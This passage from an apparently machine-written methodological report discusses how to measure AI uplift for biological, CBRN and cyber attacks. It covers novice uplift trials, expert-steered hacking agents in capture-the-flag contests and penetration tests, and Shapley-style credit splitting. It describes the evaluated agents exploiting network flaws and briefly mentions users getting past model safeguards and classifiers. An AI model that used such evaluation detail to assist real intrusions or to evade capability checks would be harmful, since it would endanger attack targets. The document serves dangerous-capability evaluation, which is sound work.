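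AI access raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, so they answered correctly about three and a half times as often. This is a large improvement, although more than four-fifths of their answers were still wrong. The headline figure is that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, but the published interval, from 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio. The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, and a ratio of odds exaggerates the change if a reader takes it as a ratio of success rates.

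The study was only partly a randomised trial. The 47 participants with a science or engineering background each usually did one long task, and the researchers assigned them at random to work with or without AI. The other ten, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered the shorter questions over two months and alternated between the two conditions in a fixed order. Alternation removes the effect of differences between people, since each person is their own control. But ten people are too few to learn much about how much other novices would vary.

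On most of the tests, the best model alone beat the novices using models. On one molecular biology test, the model alone scored 49% and the assisted novices 25%. The novices were apparently discarding good answers or failing to ask for them, so their average understated what a better user could have achieved. On three of the four tests with expert results, assisted novices also beat experts who had no AI, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which makes that comparison less impressive.

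On one long virology task, however, AI made no clear difference. The researchers had given every participant the paper describing the key method, and they suspect this removed most of the advantage of having a model that could find it. Measured uplift therefore depends on what the control arm receives as well as on the model.

The two biology studies used models from the same period, and safeguards do not explain why their results differ. Hong and colleagues had turned the classifiers off, and about 90% of the assisted participants in the digital study showed no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. A more likely explanation is that models can provide information but not practical laboratory skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, makes the same distinction and describes the evidence on laboratory tasks as mixed. A developer should not generalise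 from either result alone to all of biology.

### The missing trials of experts

These trials mostly concern people with little skill, and some exclude experts on purpose. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon (2026) set a minimum and a maximum level of education for participants. In biology, for example, people needed at least one relevant college course but could not have finished a degree. The participants wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

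The Amazon team divided participants into three groups. One planned without the model on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second, one never used the model, and one used it from the start. This let the team distinguish the model's help in creating a plan from its help in improving one. However, no group revised its plans on the second day without the model, so some of the improvement could have come from having another day to think.

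Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only for radiological attacks, even though the model's instructions sometimes reached expert standard in the other areas. A good answer from a model therefore does not prove that its user's plan will be better.

A study of skilled attackers would be harder to organise. As Paskov and colleagues point out, researchers cannot recruit the criminals or state hackers they are concerned about, so they use students or professionals with different motives and incentives. In one legal study, the researcher recruited law students because practising lawyers were too expensive. Security experts are also scarce, and a trial needs enough of them to fill two arms.

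AI could help experts either more or less than it helps novices. Experts can recognise a wrong answer and ask better questions, but they have less to gain on tasks they can already do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts in neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Paskov and colleagues cite a trial outside the dangerous domains, by Becker and colleagues, in which AI access did not improve software developers' performance.

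A 2025 hacking competition offers some evidence from more skilled people, but it was not a randomised trial. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 73% of 120 teams using AI agents under human oversight completed at least one challenge, compared with 46% of 958 teams without agents. The advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams and narrowed towards the top. But the teams registered in separate categories, so those with agents may already have been more committed or more skilled. Comparing teams of equal rank does not solve this problem, since a team's rank depends partly on how much its agent helped.

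### Averages and best efforts

An uplift trial estimates the average effect of AI access on a defined group of people, while an expert-steered run is meant to find the best result a skilled person can reach with the agent.

| | Uplift trial | Expert-steered run |
|---|---|---|
| People needed | Usually dozens or hundreds | One expert or a small team |
| Comparison without AI | Part of the design | Missing unless evaluators add it |
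| Time to a result | Usually months | Usually days or weeks |
| Main source of error | Too few successes to compare | Dependence on one helper's skill |
| What a clear success shows | AI access helps this group | This team can do the task with the agent |
| What a failure leaves open | An effect too small to detect, or better users | A more skilled team, or more attempts |

A trial's average result can hide a small group of people whom the agent helps a great deal. Suppose all novices fail at a task without an agent, and three in every 100 succeed with it. In a trial with 100 people per arm, the likely result is three successes against none, which is not statistically significant. Yet if 1,000 similar novices wanted to carry out an attack, the agent would make about 30 of them capable of it. An expert who read the three successful transcripts might also find a technique that anyone could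 copy.

Steered runs err in the other direction. Without a control arm, they cannot show whether the expert needed the agent. The expert might also succeed through a trick that few attackers know.

A trial can also mix the two methods. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. When participants in either arm got stuck, an expert helped them, for example to word another prompt. On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed the task, compared with one of the five without it. If AI had no effect, the AI arm would still get at least three of the four successes by chance about a quarter of the time. The expert help makes even that small difference hard to interpret, because the control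 arm no longer measures what people can do with the internet alone.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that such studies should not pursue statistical power, because people vary too much and the outcomes are too hard to measure. They propose recording in detail how participants succeed or fail at each stage, and letting those who fail one stage attempt the next. This would help researchers understand how AI assists people, and the step-by-step results of RAND and of Hong and colleagues show its value. But a developer that wants to claim there is little uplift still has to say how large the uplift could be, which requires enough participants for a reasonably narrow interval.

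### Cost and delay

Trials take a lot of people's time. Participants in the laboratory study attended 37 sessions on average, for a total of more than 22,000 hours. Three experts steering an agent for a full week would spend about 120 hours. The experts' time costs more per hour, and some tasks need longer campaigns, but evaluators could repeat the exercise many times for the price of the trial.

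The delay may be a more serious problem than the cost. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models during the eight weeks of the laboratory trial, and the researchers gave the AI arm access to them. The trial therefore measured the effect of a changing set of models. Hong and colleagues published the results six months after the last session. In cybersecurity, RAND published its trial in May 2026, but its follow-up shows that agents available in April could already solve the trial's challenges.

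A provider can also change a model without telling the researchers. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that a model had started to refuse more requests while their team was still designing its study, and that the earlier version was no longer available. Developers could prevent this by giving researchers access to a fixed version for the length of a trial, which would make the result easier to interpret but not more up to date.

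Vaccaro and colleagues propose to forecast the uplift of new models from their scores on standard tests. Researchers would use earlier trials to estimate how changes in those scores relate to changes in uplift, then run another trial if the forecast crossed a set limit. Such forecasts would need results from many comparable trials, and few exist. The laboratory study is another reason for caution, since models that outperformed experts on biology tests did not clearly help novices there.

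### What a null result can support

A result that is not statistically significant does not show that a model gives no uplift, because the trial may have been too small to detect it. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing, in which evaluators decide before the trial how much uplift would be acceptable, then check whether the whole confidence interval lies within that limit.

They measure uplift as a ratio, *T*/*H*, and give a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern. The main result of the laboratory trial would pass at that threshold because its interval ends at 2.62, but it would fail if the threshold were a twofold increase. A developer that chose the threshold after seeing the interval could pick one that its model met.

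The ratio of success rates with and without AI becomes unstable when almost nobody succeeds alone. If none of 40 people succeeds without AI and one of 40 succeeds with it, the estimated ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat an infinite ratio as a sign that the model gives people a new capability, which deserves the closest scrutiny. That makes sense if researchers know that people cannot do the task alone, but in a small trial a single lucky participant could produce the same result. Evaluators should therefore report the success rates and the difference between them along with the ratio.

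Suppose instead that none of the participants with AI succeeds. Since uplift in percentage points cannot exceed *T*, this result limits the danger, but only partly. If all 77 people in an AI arm failed, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true success rate would still be 3.8%. A bound that low might be reassuring for a minor crime, but not for an attack that could kill thousands of people.

Any such limit also applies only to the participants, tools and route the researchers tested. One researcher Paskov and colleagues interviewed warned that finding no uplift on one route to a harm does not rule out uplift on others. The same person distinguished between how well people use a model now and how well they might use it after several years of practice. Most trials measure current use, but an inability claim about a published model must also cover future use.

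### Using both methods

Evaluators could start with expert-steered runs to learn which harness works, which prompts help and where the agent needs correcting. They would then train the trial's treatment arm in these methods and give the control arm equally good training in ordinary tools, so that unequal training did not explain the result. This trial would come closer to measuring what novices could do after attackers had shared their best techniques, but it would still miss techniques that the experts had not discovered.

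After a trial, evaluators could rerun its tasks with each new model, as RAND did with Claude Code. If a new agent can finish a task with no more help than a novice could give, the old trial no longer supports a claim that novices would fail. If the agent fails even with an expert's help, another large trial is less urgent. These quick tests cannot measure uplift, but they can show when an earlier measurement is out of date.

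For attackers who are already skilled, evaluators could randomise tasks instead of people. Twelve security experts might each attempt eight similar networks, with four randomly assigned to be attempted with the agent and four without. Each expert should attempt each network only once. That would give 48 attempts in each condition, and differences in skill between the experts would largely cancel out. Evaluators could also run the agent alone on the same networks to see what the experts contributed. Twelve experts are still too few to show how much skilled attackers vary, so evaluators should report the best team's result alongside the average.

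## How much expert help changes what agents achieve

Researchers can measure what expert help adds by running the same agent on the same tasks with and without it. Many published comparisons are less controlled, because the assisted and unassisted runs also differ in their software or in the people involved. They still give some idea of how large the gain can be, and of how human involvement can reduce it or turn it into a loss.

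### A university hacking contest

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) compared people and agents on the same capture-the-flag challenges. The researchers, from the American university William & Mary and from IBM, held a 24-hour contest on campus. They wrote 17 new challenges for it with help from a security firm, so the models were unlikely to have seen the solutions in training. Each challenge was worth 300, 500 or 1,000 points, depending on difficulty, for a total of 7,700.

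Of the 95 contestants, 41 took part in the study. Most were undergraduates, and 17 had never entered such a contest. They could use three Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Haiku 3.5, through a chat assistant. The assistant could suggest commands and write code, but contestants generally ran these on their own machines and submitted the answers themselves.

The researchers also ran the three models as autonomous agents on the same challenges, each in four harnesses, for a total of 12 configurations. One harness was Claude Code, two came from academic projects on capture-the-flag challenges, and one was a proprietary security agent that had done well in an earlier contest for AI agents. Each configuration had up to three attempts at every challenge. With Sonnet, the spending limits for the first, second and third attempts were $3, $5 and $10.

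The table shows how many of the 17 challenges each configuration solved.

| Harness | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary agent | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Code | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| NYU agent | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Cybench agent | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The proprietary agent with Sonnet scored 4,900 points, which would have put it second among the human teams. The Cybench agent scored 900 with the same model. Tang and colleagues attribute much of this difference to tools. The two stronger harnesses let the model install software and type commands directly, while the academic ones restricted it to custom tools, some of which could not handle an interactive website.

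### What the developers' help added

After the autonomous runs, the researchers asked the developers of the proprietary agent to retry the five challenges it had failed. The developers could watch the agent, give it hints, install tools or do a step for it. With this help, the agent solved two of the five, and its score rose to 5,700, ahead of every human team.

The two challenges were worth 800 points together, so by the organisers' grading one was easy and the other was medium. Help raised the share of challenges solved from 71% to 82%. Replacing a poor harness with a good one made a bigger difference, taking Sonnet from 3 challenges solved to 12.

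For an inability claim, however, the results on the five failed challenges matter more than the average. None of the 12 configurations had solved any of them. An evaluator who saw only the autonomous runs might have concluded that the models could not solve these challenges, and would have been wrong about at least two. At least two of the three that remained unsolved were ones that no human team had solved either, so the developers may have come close to the limit of what contestants at this level could do.

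Five challenges are very few, and the developers retried only the agent's failures, so its score could not fall. Tang and colleagues also do not report a rerun in which the agent had the same extra budget but no help, so some of the gain could have come from having another attempt.

The published costs make this less likely. The agent spent about $95 on the whole contest. If every failed attempt exhausted its budget, the five unsolved challenges cost $18 each, or $90 in total, which leaves about $5 for the 12 it solved. The costs for each type of challenge imply that the agent solved all 12 on its first attempt. Its second and third attempts at the other five had larger budgets but also failed.

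Ten failed attempts do not rule out luck, though, because they are compatible with a success rate of up to about 25% per attempt. At that rate, one more autonomous attempt at each of the five challenges would have a 37% chance of producing two or more successes, compared with 2% if the success rate were 5%. A few dozen more autonomous runs would have narrowed this range cheaply.

The helpers had developed the agent and knew how it tends to fail and how to redirect it, so they may have helped more than an equally skilled attacker who had just obtained the tool. But they may not have been specialists in every field the challenges covered. Some of their help required little expertise. On the reverse-engineering challenge, they also supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, a repair that METR's rule on spurious failures would allow even in a test without expert help.

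### Contestants who held the models back

Many contestants achieved much less with the same models than the best autonomous agent did. Tang and colleagues read 168 chat logs from 38 participants and recorded each request and whether it succeeded. Participants who reported more experience solving security challenges with AI succeeded in 62% of the tasks they gave the assistant, compared with 27% for those with little experience.

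The way users prompted the model may help explain the difference. In the logs, experienced users gave the model more technical detail and led it through a problem in steps. Less experienced users often pasted in the whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this", and some asked repeatedly in the hope of a better answer. They also phrased requests in ways that led the model to refuse. Users with little AI experience accounted for 91% of refusals, although the researchers counted only 19.

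Even experienced participants rarely questioned what the model proposed. They typically returned the output of a suggested command within 23 seconds, and users rejected suggested commands or code less than 1% of the time. The person who wrote the challenges reviewed some of the logs and concluded that such users were merely passing text between the model and the computer.

The 62% and 27% figures are less precise than they look. They leave out tasks whose outcome the researchers could not determine, which were a third of all completed tasks. Only one person judged the logs, and participants rated their own experience. Those who knew more about AI may also have known more about security or chosen easier tasks.

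Security knowledge made a visible difference in one case. On a challenge involving the software of an unfamiliar hardware device, one team added its own technical observations to its prompts and solved the whole first part, which no autonomous agent in the review had managed. On an easier programming challenge, the same team gave the assistant only the original text and did no better than the autonomous agents. This is only an anecdote, but the comparison is useful because the same people worked on both challenges.

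Tang and colleagues conclude that people often limited results more than the models' reasoning did. The contest does not fully isolate that effect, because contestants had to relay commands through a chat window while the best agents could act directly on a computer. If the contestants had used the proprietary agent, they might have beaten its autonomous score even with mediocre prompts.

Judging by the logs, security expertise alone does not seem to qualify someone to steer an agent. Of the three participants with at least intermediate security skills but little AI experience, two solved no more than one challenge. Among those with little security knowledge but a lot of AI experience, 64% reached middling or high scores, though judging by the percentages, this group probably had only 11 people. An evaluation team of accomplished hackers who had rarely used agents could therefore underestimate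 what a less skilled attacker would achieve.

### Hints for an agent on a real network

Researchers can also measure the effect of help by varying how much they give. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) tested ARTEMIS, a harness that directs several agents at once, and ten security professionals on the same university network of about 8,000 machines. One version of ARTEMIS came second overall, with nine valid findings.

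ARTEMIS had missed some flaws that the professionals found. The researchers chose four of these and ran another version of the harness, based on OpenAI's GPT-5, with five levels of hints. It had one attempt of up to two hours at each level. The table shows whether it found the intended flaw.

| Flaw | High | Medium | Low | Information only | Host only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server that lets anyone send official-looking email | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
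| Login page that exposes its database | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Profile page that runs an attacker's code | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Remote console that needs no password | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |

ARTEMIS found every flaw when given some level of hint, so Lin and colleagues infer that its main difficulty was recognising promising weaknesses rather than exploiting them. Expert advice should be particularly valuable to an agent like this, because a person who points it to the right page may remove the only obstacle while leaving the agent to carry out the attack.

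More detailed hints did not always produce better results. The agent found the profile-page flaw with low hints but missed it with medium ones, although chance could easily explain this because it made only one attempt at each level. The remote console result is also uncertain, because the study's text lists the successful levels as medium and high, while its table lists them as medium and "host only", the level with the least help. If the text is right, the agent found all four flaws with the strongest hints and none at the two weakest levels. If the table is right, it found the console with the least help and missed it with the most.

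The researchers gave all the hints before the runs began, so their help was preparation and the runs were autonomous. They already knew about the flaws, whereas a real attacker's expert would have to work out where to look and might direct the agent to the wrong place. The experiment shows how much the right information can help, but not how often an expert would supply it.

An expert watching the run could also have told ARTEMIS to keep looking after it found a minor problem on a machine, even without knowing what else was there. ARTEMIS often reported the minor problem and moved on before finding the serious one. It did this with the remote console, through which 80% of the professionals had gained control of a Windows machine.

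### Hybrid teams and a shared discovery

A 2025 student contest let teams choose how much of the work to do themselves and how much to leave to AI. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22 teams that attempted the same 16 challenges over ten days. Seventeen teams chatted with a model and ran tools themselves. Two built agents that worked alone. Three used a hybrid approach, in which people stepped in when an agent got stuck.

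The conversational teams solved an average of 2.7 challenges, although the study's challenge-by-challenge counts imply 3.2. The autonomous teams averaged 5.5 and the hybrid teams 7.7. Conversation with a model did worst, an agent alone did better, and an agent with occasional help did best, which fits the results of the university contest.

The groups are too small to support a much stronger conclusion. The two autonomous teams solved five and six challenges, while the hybrid teams solved five, nine and nine. Teams picked their own approach, so the more skilled or committed ones may have chosen to combine an agent with human help. The analysis also left out teams that solved nothing.

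The benefit of hybrid teams seemed to vary by type of challenge. In reverse engineering, the autonomous teams solved none in six attempts (two teams with three challenges each), while the hybrid teams solved four in nine. On web challenges, the autonomous teams solved three in six and the hybrid teams three in nine. One different result could change the web comparison, so it is weak evidence that people hindered the agents. The reverse-engineering result is somewhat more persuasive because people in the university contest also did better than the average agent in that category.

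In a professional setting, an unassisted agent found at least one difficult flaw that an expert-steered agent also found. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week search for weaknesses in a copy of the institute's research platform. An autonomous agent started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach forbidden data. Separately, a security researcher directed a commercial coding agent, approved each action and pursued the best leads by hand.

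Both approaches found the same weakness, which took five steps to exploit. AISI's engineers could follow the attack once they saw it, but they considered it unintuitive and doubted that a routine review would have found the weakness. Expert steering was therefore not needed to find this weakness, even though doing so required a long chain of reasoning.

Both approaches found the same flaw in this exercise, but steering may still make a difference in general. AISI gives no success rates or times for the two approaches, and does not specify which models it used for each. Either approach could have found the flaw days before the other, and one may be much more likely to find the next flaw.

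AISI also tried having a coding agent review the platform's source code. This took the least human effort to start but the most overall, because experienced engineers had to sort the serious findings from many false or exaggerated ones. An autonomous run can therefore still need a lot of expert work afterwards. An attacker who could not do that work might find real flaws but not know which ones to use.

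Some comparisons favour autonomous agents only because the autonomous and human-assisted systems use different tools. *APT-Agent* (2026) reports that an autonomous tool succeeded in 84% of 70 attempts to break into a set of vulnerable services, while PentestGPT, which relies on a human operator, succeeded in 19%. But the study counted any PentestGPT run with more than three human interventions as a failure. The rule is reasonable for comparing how automated the tools are, but it makes the results a poor measure of what a person could achieve with either tool, since an attacker could intervene more than three times.

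### When help lowers performance

The argument that an agent will fail alone if it fails with an expert depends on help never lowering performance (*A* ≤ *T*). None of these cybersecurity studies tests that assumption cleanly. In the university contest, the developers helped only where the agent had already failed, so they could not have lowered its score. The contestants could have lowered performance, but they used a chat assistant rather than the agent that beat most of them.

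Biology provides a clearer example, though with novices. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored novices who used them, so *T*, here the success rate of a novice with the model, was often lower than *A*. This was apparently because the novices did not get the models' best performance. Experts may make the same mistake, though they should make it less often in their own field.

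Experts could also steer an agent away from an opportunity they would not have pursued themselves. On the university network, 60% of the professionals found a flaw in one server-management page, but none found the same flaw in an older machine whose page their browsers refused to load. ARTEMIS works through a command line and set its tool to ignore the security warning. An expert steering it might have called the machine a dead end. Lin and colleagues did not test this, but they saw the professionals give up.

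Waiting for expert help can slow an agent down, even when the advice is good. *PentestAgent* (2024), an early comparison based on GPT-3.5, found that gathering information took 1,199 seconds with PentestGPT and its human operator and 220 seconds with a more automated tool, though the two tools also differed in other ways. Under a fixed time limit, a careful operator who approves every command could prevent an agent from finishing an attack it would have completed alone.

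The assumption *A* ≤ *T* is much safer if people help only after an autonomous attempt has failed, because the team keeps every success the agent achieves alone and adds any that come from helping with the rest. The stronger teams in the university contest worked similarly, delegating whole challenges to the model early on and later breaking the harder ones into smaller tasks and becoming more involved.

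This procedure works only if the team can tell that an attempt has failed and has time for another. Failure is obvious in a capture-the-flag challenge. In a real intrusion, a failed attempt might alert the defenders or crash the target, and the agent might wrongly report success. Evaluators should give the autonomous agent the same total budget, so they don't credit the helper with the effect of a second try.

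### Whether the gain shrinks as models improve

Help made a much larger difference in an early study than in the university contest. In *AutoPenBench* (2024), an autonomous agent completed 21% of 33 hacking tasks, and an assisted version completed 64%. On tasks based on real-world vulnerabilities, the rates were 9% and 73%. In the 2026 contest, the developers' help added only 12 percentage points.

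It is tempting to conclude that better models need people less. But the gain in percentage points has to shrink as agents improve, because fewer failures remain for anyone to correct. An agent that succeeds in 90% of tasks cannot gain more than 10 points, however good its helper is. A fairer measure is the share of the agent's failures that help turns into successes:

*r* = (*T* − *A*) / (1 − *A*)

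By this measure, the difference between the two studies is much smaller.

| Comparison | Agent alone | Agent with help | Gain in points | Share of failures recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AutoPenBench*, all tasks | 21% | 64% | 43 | 54% |
| *AutoPenBench*, real-world vulnerabilities | 9% | 73% | 64 | 70% |
| Tang and colleagues, best agent | 71% | 82% | 12 | 40% |

The last figure comes from two successes in five challenges, and its 95% confidence interval is about 5% to 85%. The true share could therefore have risen or fallen since 2024. The tasks, models and helpers also changed between the studies. METR's small repair experiment with GPT-4o happened to produce the same 40%, even though its testers contributed no technical ideas.

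Expert help could plausibly become more or less useful as models improve. Better models make fewer simple mistakes, so few experts may be able to fix the failures that remain. A model may eventually know more than its helper, whose advice would then be more likely to mislead it. But a better model can also do more with a short hint, because it may be stuck at only one stage.

Researchers could test this by having the same kind of expert help weak and strong models with the same tasks. In the university contest, the proprietary agent failed 14 challenges with Haiku and 5 with Sonnet. If the developers had also helped the Haiku version, the researchers could have compared how much each model gained on the five challenges that both had failed. They would have needed different helpers for each model, or different but equally hard challenges, because someone who had solved a challenge with one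 model would already know the answer when helping the other.

Even if the average gain is shrinking, developers cannot assume that help matters little for the tasks covered by an inability claim. The agent rarely or never succeeds at those tasks alone, so help has the most room to change the result. Sonnet's best agent solved most of the university's challenges alone, but on the five that no configuration could solve, its success rate rose from zero to 40% when the developers helped.

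## Separating the model's contribution from the human's

When an expert-steered run succeeds, evaluators have to decide how much of the success to credit to the model. This can be hard even when the record lists everything the helper did, as one run from the university hacking contest shows.

### Three interventions in one run

The challenge was a program with a graphical window that revealed the secret string to anyone who entered the right password. According to Tang and colleagues, the autonomous agent tried to open the program to see how it behaved. Its sandbox (the isolated system it worked in) had a command line but no display, so the program could not start. The agent used up its budget trying to fix this.

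On a later attempt, a person with experience in reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions from its compiled code, intervened three times:

1. The helper stopped the agent from trying to open the program and had it read the program's code instead, a method called static analysis.
2. The helper supplied a list of common passwords after a firewall blocked the download.
3. The helper checked the decryption step and then prompted the agent to inspect more of the code.

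The agent then found that the program called a random-number function thousands of times. Such functions usually return the next number in a fixed sequence, so a copy of the program that skips the earlier calls gets the wrong numbers. The agent reproduced the calls and recovered the string.

The password list is the clearest case of repairing the test, since an attacker's own computer would not have that firewall. But Tang and colleagues do not say who chose the list. If the agent asked for it, the helper only restored a missing resource. If the helper chose it, the helper also gave the agent a hint that the password was probably a common one.

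Judges could reasonably disagree about the first intervention. Anyone could see that the agent was repeating a failed approach, and a tester could have removed the cause by giving the sandbox a virtual display, but the helper changed the agent's method instead. One judge might call this a repair, because the advice "if a program will not run, read its code" could go into every prompt. Another might disagree, because choosing the method is a large part of reverse engineering.

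Other agents' logs slightly support the first judge's view. On what appears to be the same challenge, Claude Code and the NYU agent found the hash, a scrambled form of the password, but could not crack it. They got past the display problem without help, so the first intervention probably corrected one agent's bad habit rather than a general limit of the models.

The third intervention looks most like expertise. The advice to "inspect more of the code" requires no technical knowledge, but the helper gave it after confirming that the decryption step was right, and so knew that the missing piece was elsewhere. A non-expert would not have known when to say it. METR's rule would probably forbid this intervention and leave the first open to argument.

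The classification matters because no agent had solved this challenge alone and, judging by the contest's results, only about one human team in 43 did. A lenient judge would conclude that the agent could have succeeded alone in a working test environment, while a strict judge would count the run only as evidence of what an agent can do with an expert's help.

Evaluators could narrow the disagreement by running the agent again without a helper, but with a display and the password list. If it succeeded, the helper's technical advice was unnecessary. They could also save the agent's state before each intervention and continue from a copy without the helper's input. The three interventions probably depended on one another, since the password list was useless to an agent still trying to open a window. If so, removing any one of them would cause failure, and evaluators could not credit each with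 a third of the success.

### Comparing four conditions

The same problem arises when evaluators divide credit between a person and a model. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing people alone, the AI alone and both together. Comparing the joint result with the AI's result alone shows whether the people add anything or merely pass on its answers.

A fourth condition, with neither the model nor the human, completes the comparison. Its success rate is often zero, but an ordinary scanning program might find a flaw by itself, and random guesses are right 25% of the time on four-option questions.

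Suppose evaluators run all four conditions on a set of hacking tasks. As before, *H* is the success rate with the expert alone, *A* with the agent alone and *T* with both together. *N* is the success rate with neither.

| Condition | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Neither (*N*) | 0% |
| Expert alone (*H*) | 20% |
| Agent alone (*A*) | 30% |
| Expert and agent (*T*) | 70% |

The uplift is *T* − *H* = 50 percentage points, and the gain from help is *T* − *A* = 40 points. These cannot be the two partners' shares of the result, because they add up to 90 points and the team achieved only 70. Both figures include the 20 points by which the team's success rate exceeds the sum of the two solo rates.

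A Shapley split, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, avoids this double counting. It considers every order in which the partners could join and averages what each one adds:

- If the agent comes first, it adds 30 points and the expert then adds 40.
- If the expert comes first, the expert adds 20 points and the agent then adds 50.

The agent's share is therefore (30 + 50) / 2 = 40 points, and the expert's is (20 + 40) / 2 = 30. In general,

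agent's share = ½[(*A* − *N*) + (*T* − *H*)]

expert's share = ½[(*H* − *N*) + (*T* − *A*)]

In this example, each partner gets its solo result plus half of the extra 20 points. Splitting the extra equally is a convention, and evaluators could instead divide all 70 points in proportion to the solo results, which would give the agent 42 and the expert 28. They could also give the whole extra to the agent (50 and 20) or to the expert (30 and 40). All of these splits fit the measured success rates, and more runs would not show which is right, because the extra successes occur only when both partners are present.

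The clearest example is a safe with two locks, where the expert has one key and the agent has the other. They can always open it together, but never alone. The Shapley split gives each half the credit because their roles are symmetrical, even though neither opened half the safe.

The gain from working together also depends on which tasks the expert and the agent can each solve alone. If they worked separately and their successes were independent, at least one of them would succeed on 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 44% of the tasks. That figure would be 30% if the agent could solve everything the expert could, and 50% if they never solved the same task. Working together therefore adds between 20 and 40 points to what they could achieve separately. To find out where in that range the gain falls, evaluators need to record results for each task as well as the overall rates.

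A share of credit is also a poor measure of danger. Suppose a better expert completes 60% of tasks alone and 80% with the same agent. The agent's Shapley share falls from 40 points to (30 + 20) / 2 = 25, although the model has not changed and the team succeeds more often. A developer should therefore not use the model's share as evidence that the model is safe. The relevant figure is *A* for claims about what the model can do alone, *T* − *H* for claims about uplift, and *T* for claims about whether attackers with such an expert would succeed.

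In the contest, the agent failed in its autonomous attempts at the graphical program and succeeded with help, which is some evidence that the help improved its performance. But nobody measured what the helper could have done alone. The human teams' results can't substitute for that measurement, because those teams could use an AI chat assistant.

### Controls for the helper's contribution

Even the gain from help can include effects that have nothing to do with expertise. Six controls help evaluators find them.

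| Control | Error it detects |
|---|---|
| Unaided rerun with the same total budget | Crediting the helper with the effect of another try |
| Prompt to continue, with no other content | Mistaking the effect of restarting the agent for that of advice |
| Weaker model with the same expert | Crediting the new model with work the expert did |
| Non-expert helper with the same model | Crediting expertise with what ordinary attention can achieve |
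| Hints written before the run | Crediting live judgement with what fixed information can achieve |
| Helper who does not know the solution | Mistaking a leaked answer for skilled guidance |

The unaided rerun is especially important if people help only after the agent has failed. An agent that succeeds in 30% of attempts will fail three times in a row about a third of the time, and its next attempt still has a 30% chance of success. A more precise version of the rerun copies the run just before the first intervention, so that one copy gets help and the other continues without it on the same remaining budget.

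Sending the agent only the word "continue" tests whether it just needed prompting to keep working. Evaluators can send this message at the times when a helper intervened in a different run, so that the timing doesn't act as a hint.

The weaker-model control needs careful interpretation. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) tested a version of it with 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, randomly assigning online participants to work with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. When the models answered alone, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate on average. With users, its lead shrank to 9 points if people could consult the model immediately, and to 5 if they had to answer the question themselves first.

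A small gap like this can mean that the person did much of the work or that the person held the stronger model back. Chang and colleagues found signs of both. Users sometimes caught the weaker model's mistakes, while on mathematics questions users with GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o alone. If an expert gets similar results with an old and a new model, a developer therefore cannot conclude that the new one is no more dangerous. The developer should also compare the two models in autonomous runs and with other helpers.

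A non-expert helper should have as much practice with AI agents as the expert. Otherwise the two helpers differ in both expertise and experience with agents, and contestants' experience with AI appeared to matter a great deal in the university contest. Giving the agent hints written in advance tests how much information helps when no one is reacting to the agent's progress. If the hints work as well as a live expert, an attacker could put them in the harness and run the agent unattended.

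Even a helper who did not write the task can find clues to its solution in earlier attempts, so evaluators should withhold those attempts. The developers who helped in the university contest returned to challenges their own agent had already failed, so they could have learned from those failures which parts were hard. An attacker could learn this way only by making repeated attempts on the same target.

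Suppose evaluators use most of these controls on a set of hard tasks and get the following success rates:

- unaided rerun: 10%
- bare prompt to continue: 12%
- non-expert helper: 25%
- hints written in advance: 30%
- expert who does not know the solution: 55%
- the same expert with a weaker model: 15%

Going by the first figure, 10 of the expert's 55 points could have come from another try. An attentive non-expert gets the agent to 25%, so the 10% figure could not support a claim about what novices are unable to do. The expert adds another 30 points but achieves little with the weaker model, which is good evidence that the newer model contributes to the result.

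By the formula for uplift trials, evaluators would need about 42 runs per condition to distinguish 25% from 55% reliably, but more than 4,000 to distinguish 10% from 12%. They can automate the second comparison because it needs no human helper. For the first, they need several experts, because 42 runs with the same one would reveal little about how much experts differ.

### Counting rescues and spoiled answers

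Researchers in other fields study the same problem under the name of human-AI synergy. In the strict sense, a team shows synergy only if it does better than either partner alone. Vaccaro and colleagues measure this with the ratio *T* / max(*H*, *A*). For the first expert in the example above, this ratio is 70/30, or about 2.3, while the uplift ratio (*T*/*H*) is 3.5.

Uplift is more common than synergy. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments that found people with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever partner was better alone. When the AI was better than the person, adding the person often made the result worse.

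The design of those experiments may explain part of this. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the data and found tentative evidence of higher synergy in studies that told participants whether their answers had been right. An expert who steers a hacking agent often gets such feedback, because an exploit either works or fails. The average result could therefore understate the synergy in expert-steered runs, though nobody has tested this directly.

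Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, explain synergy by looking at who corrects whose errors. For each case they record whether the person was right, whether the AI was right and whether the final decision was right. The gain from help then has a simple form:

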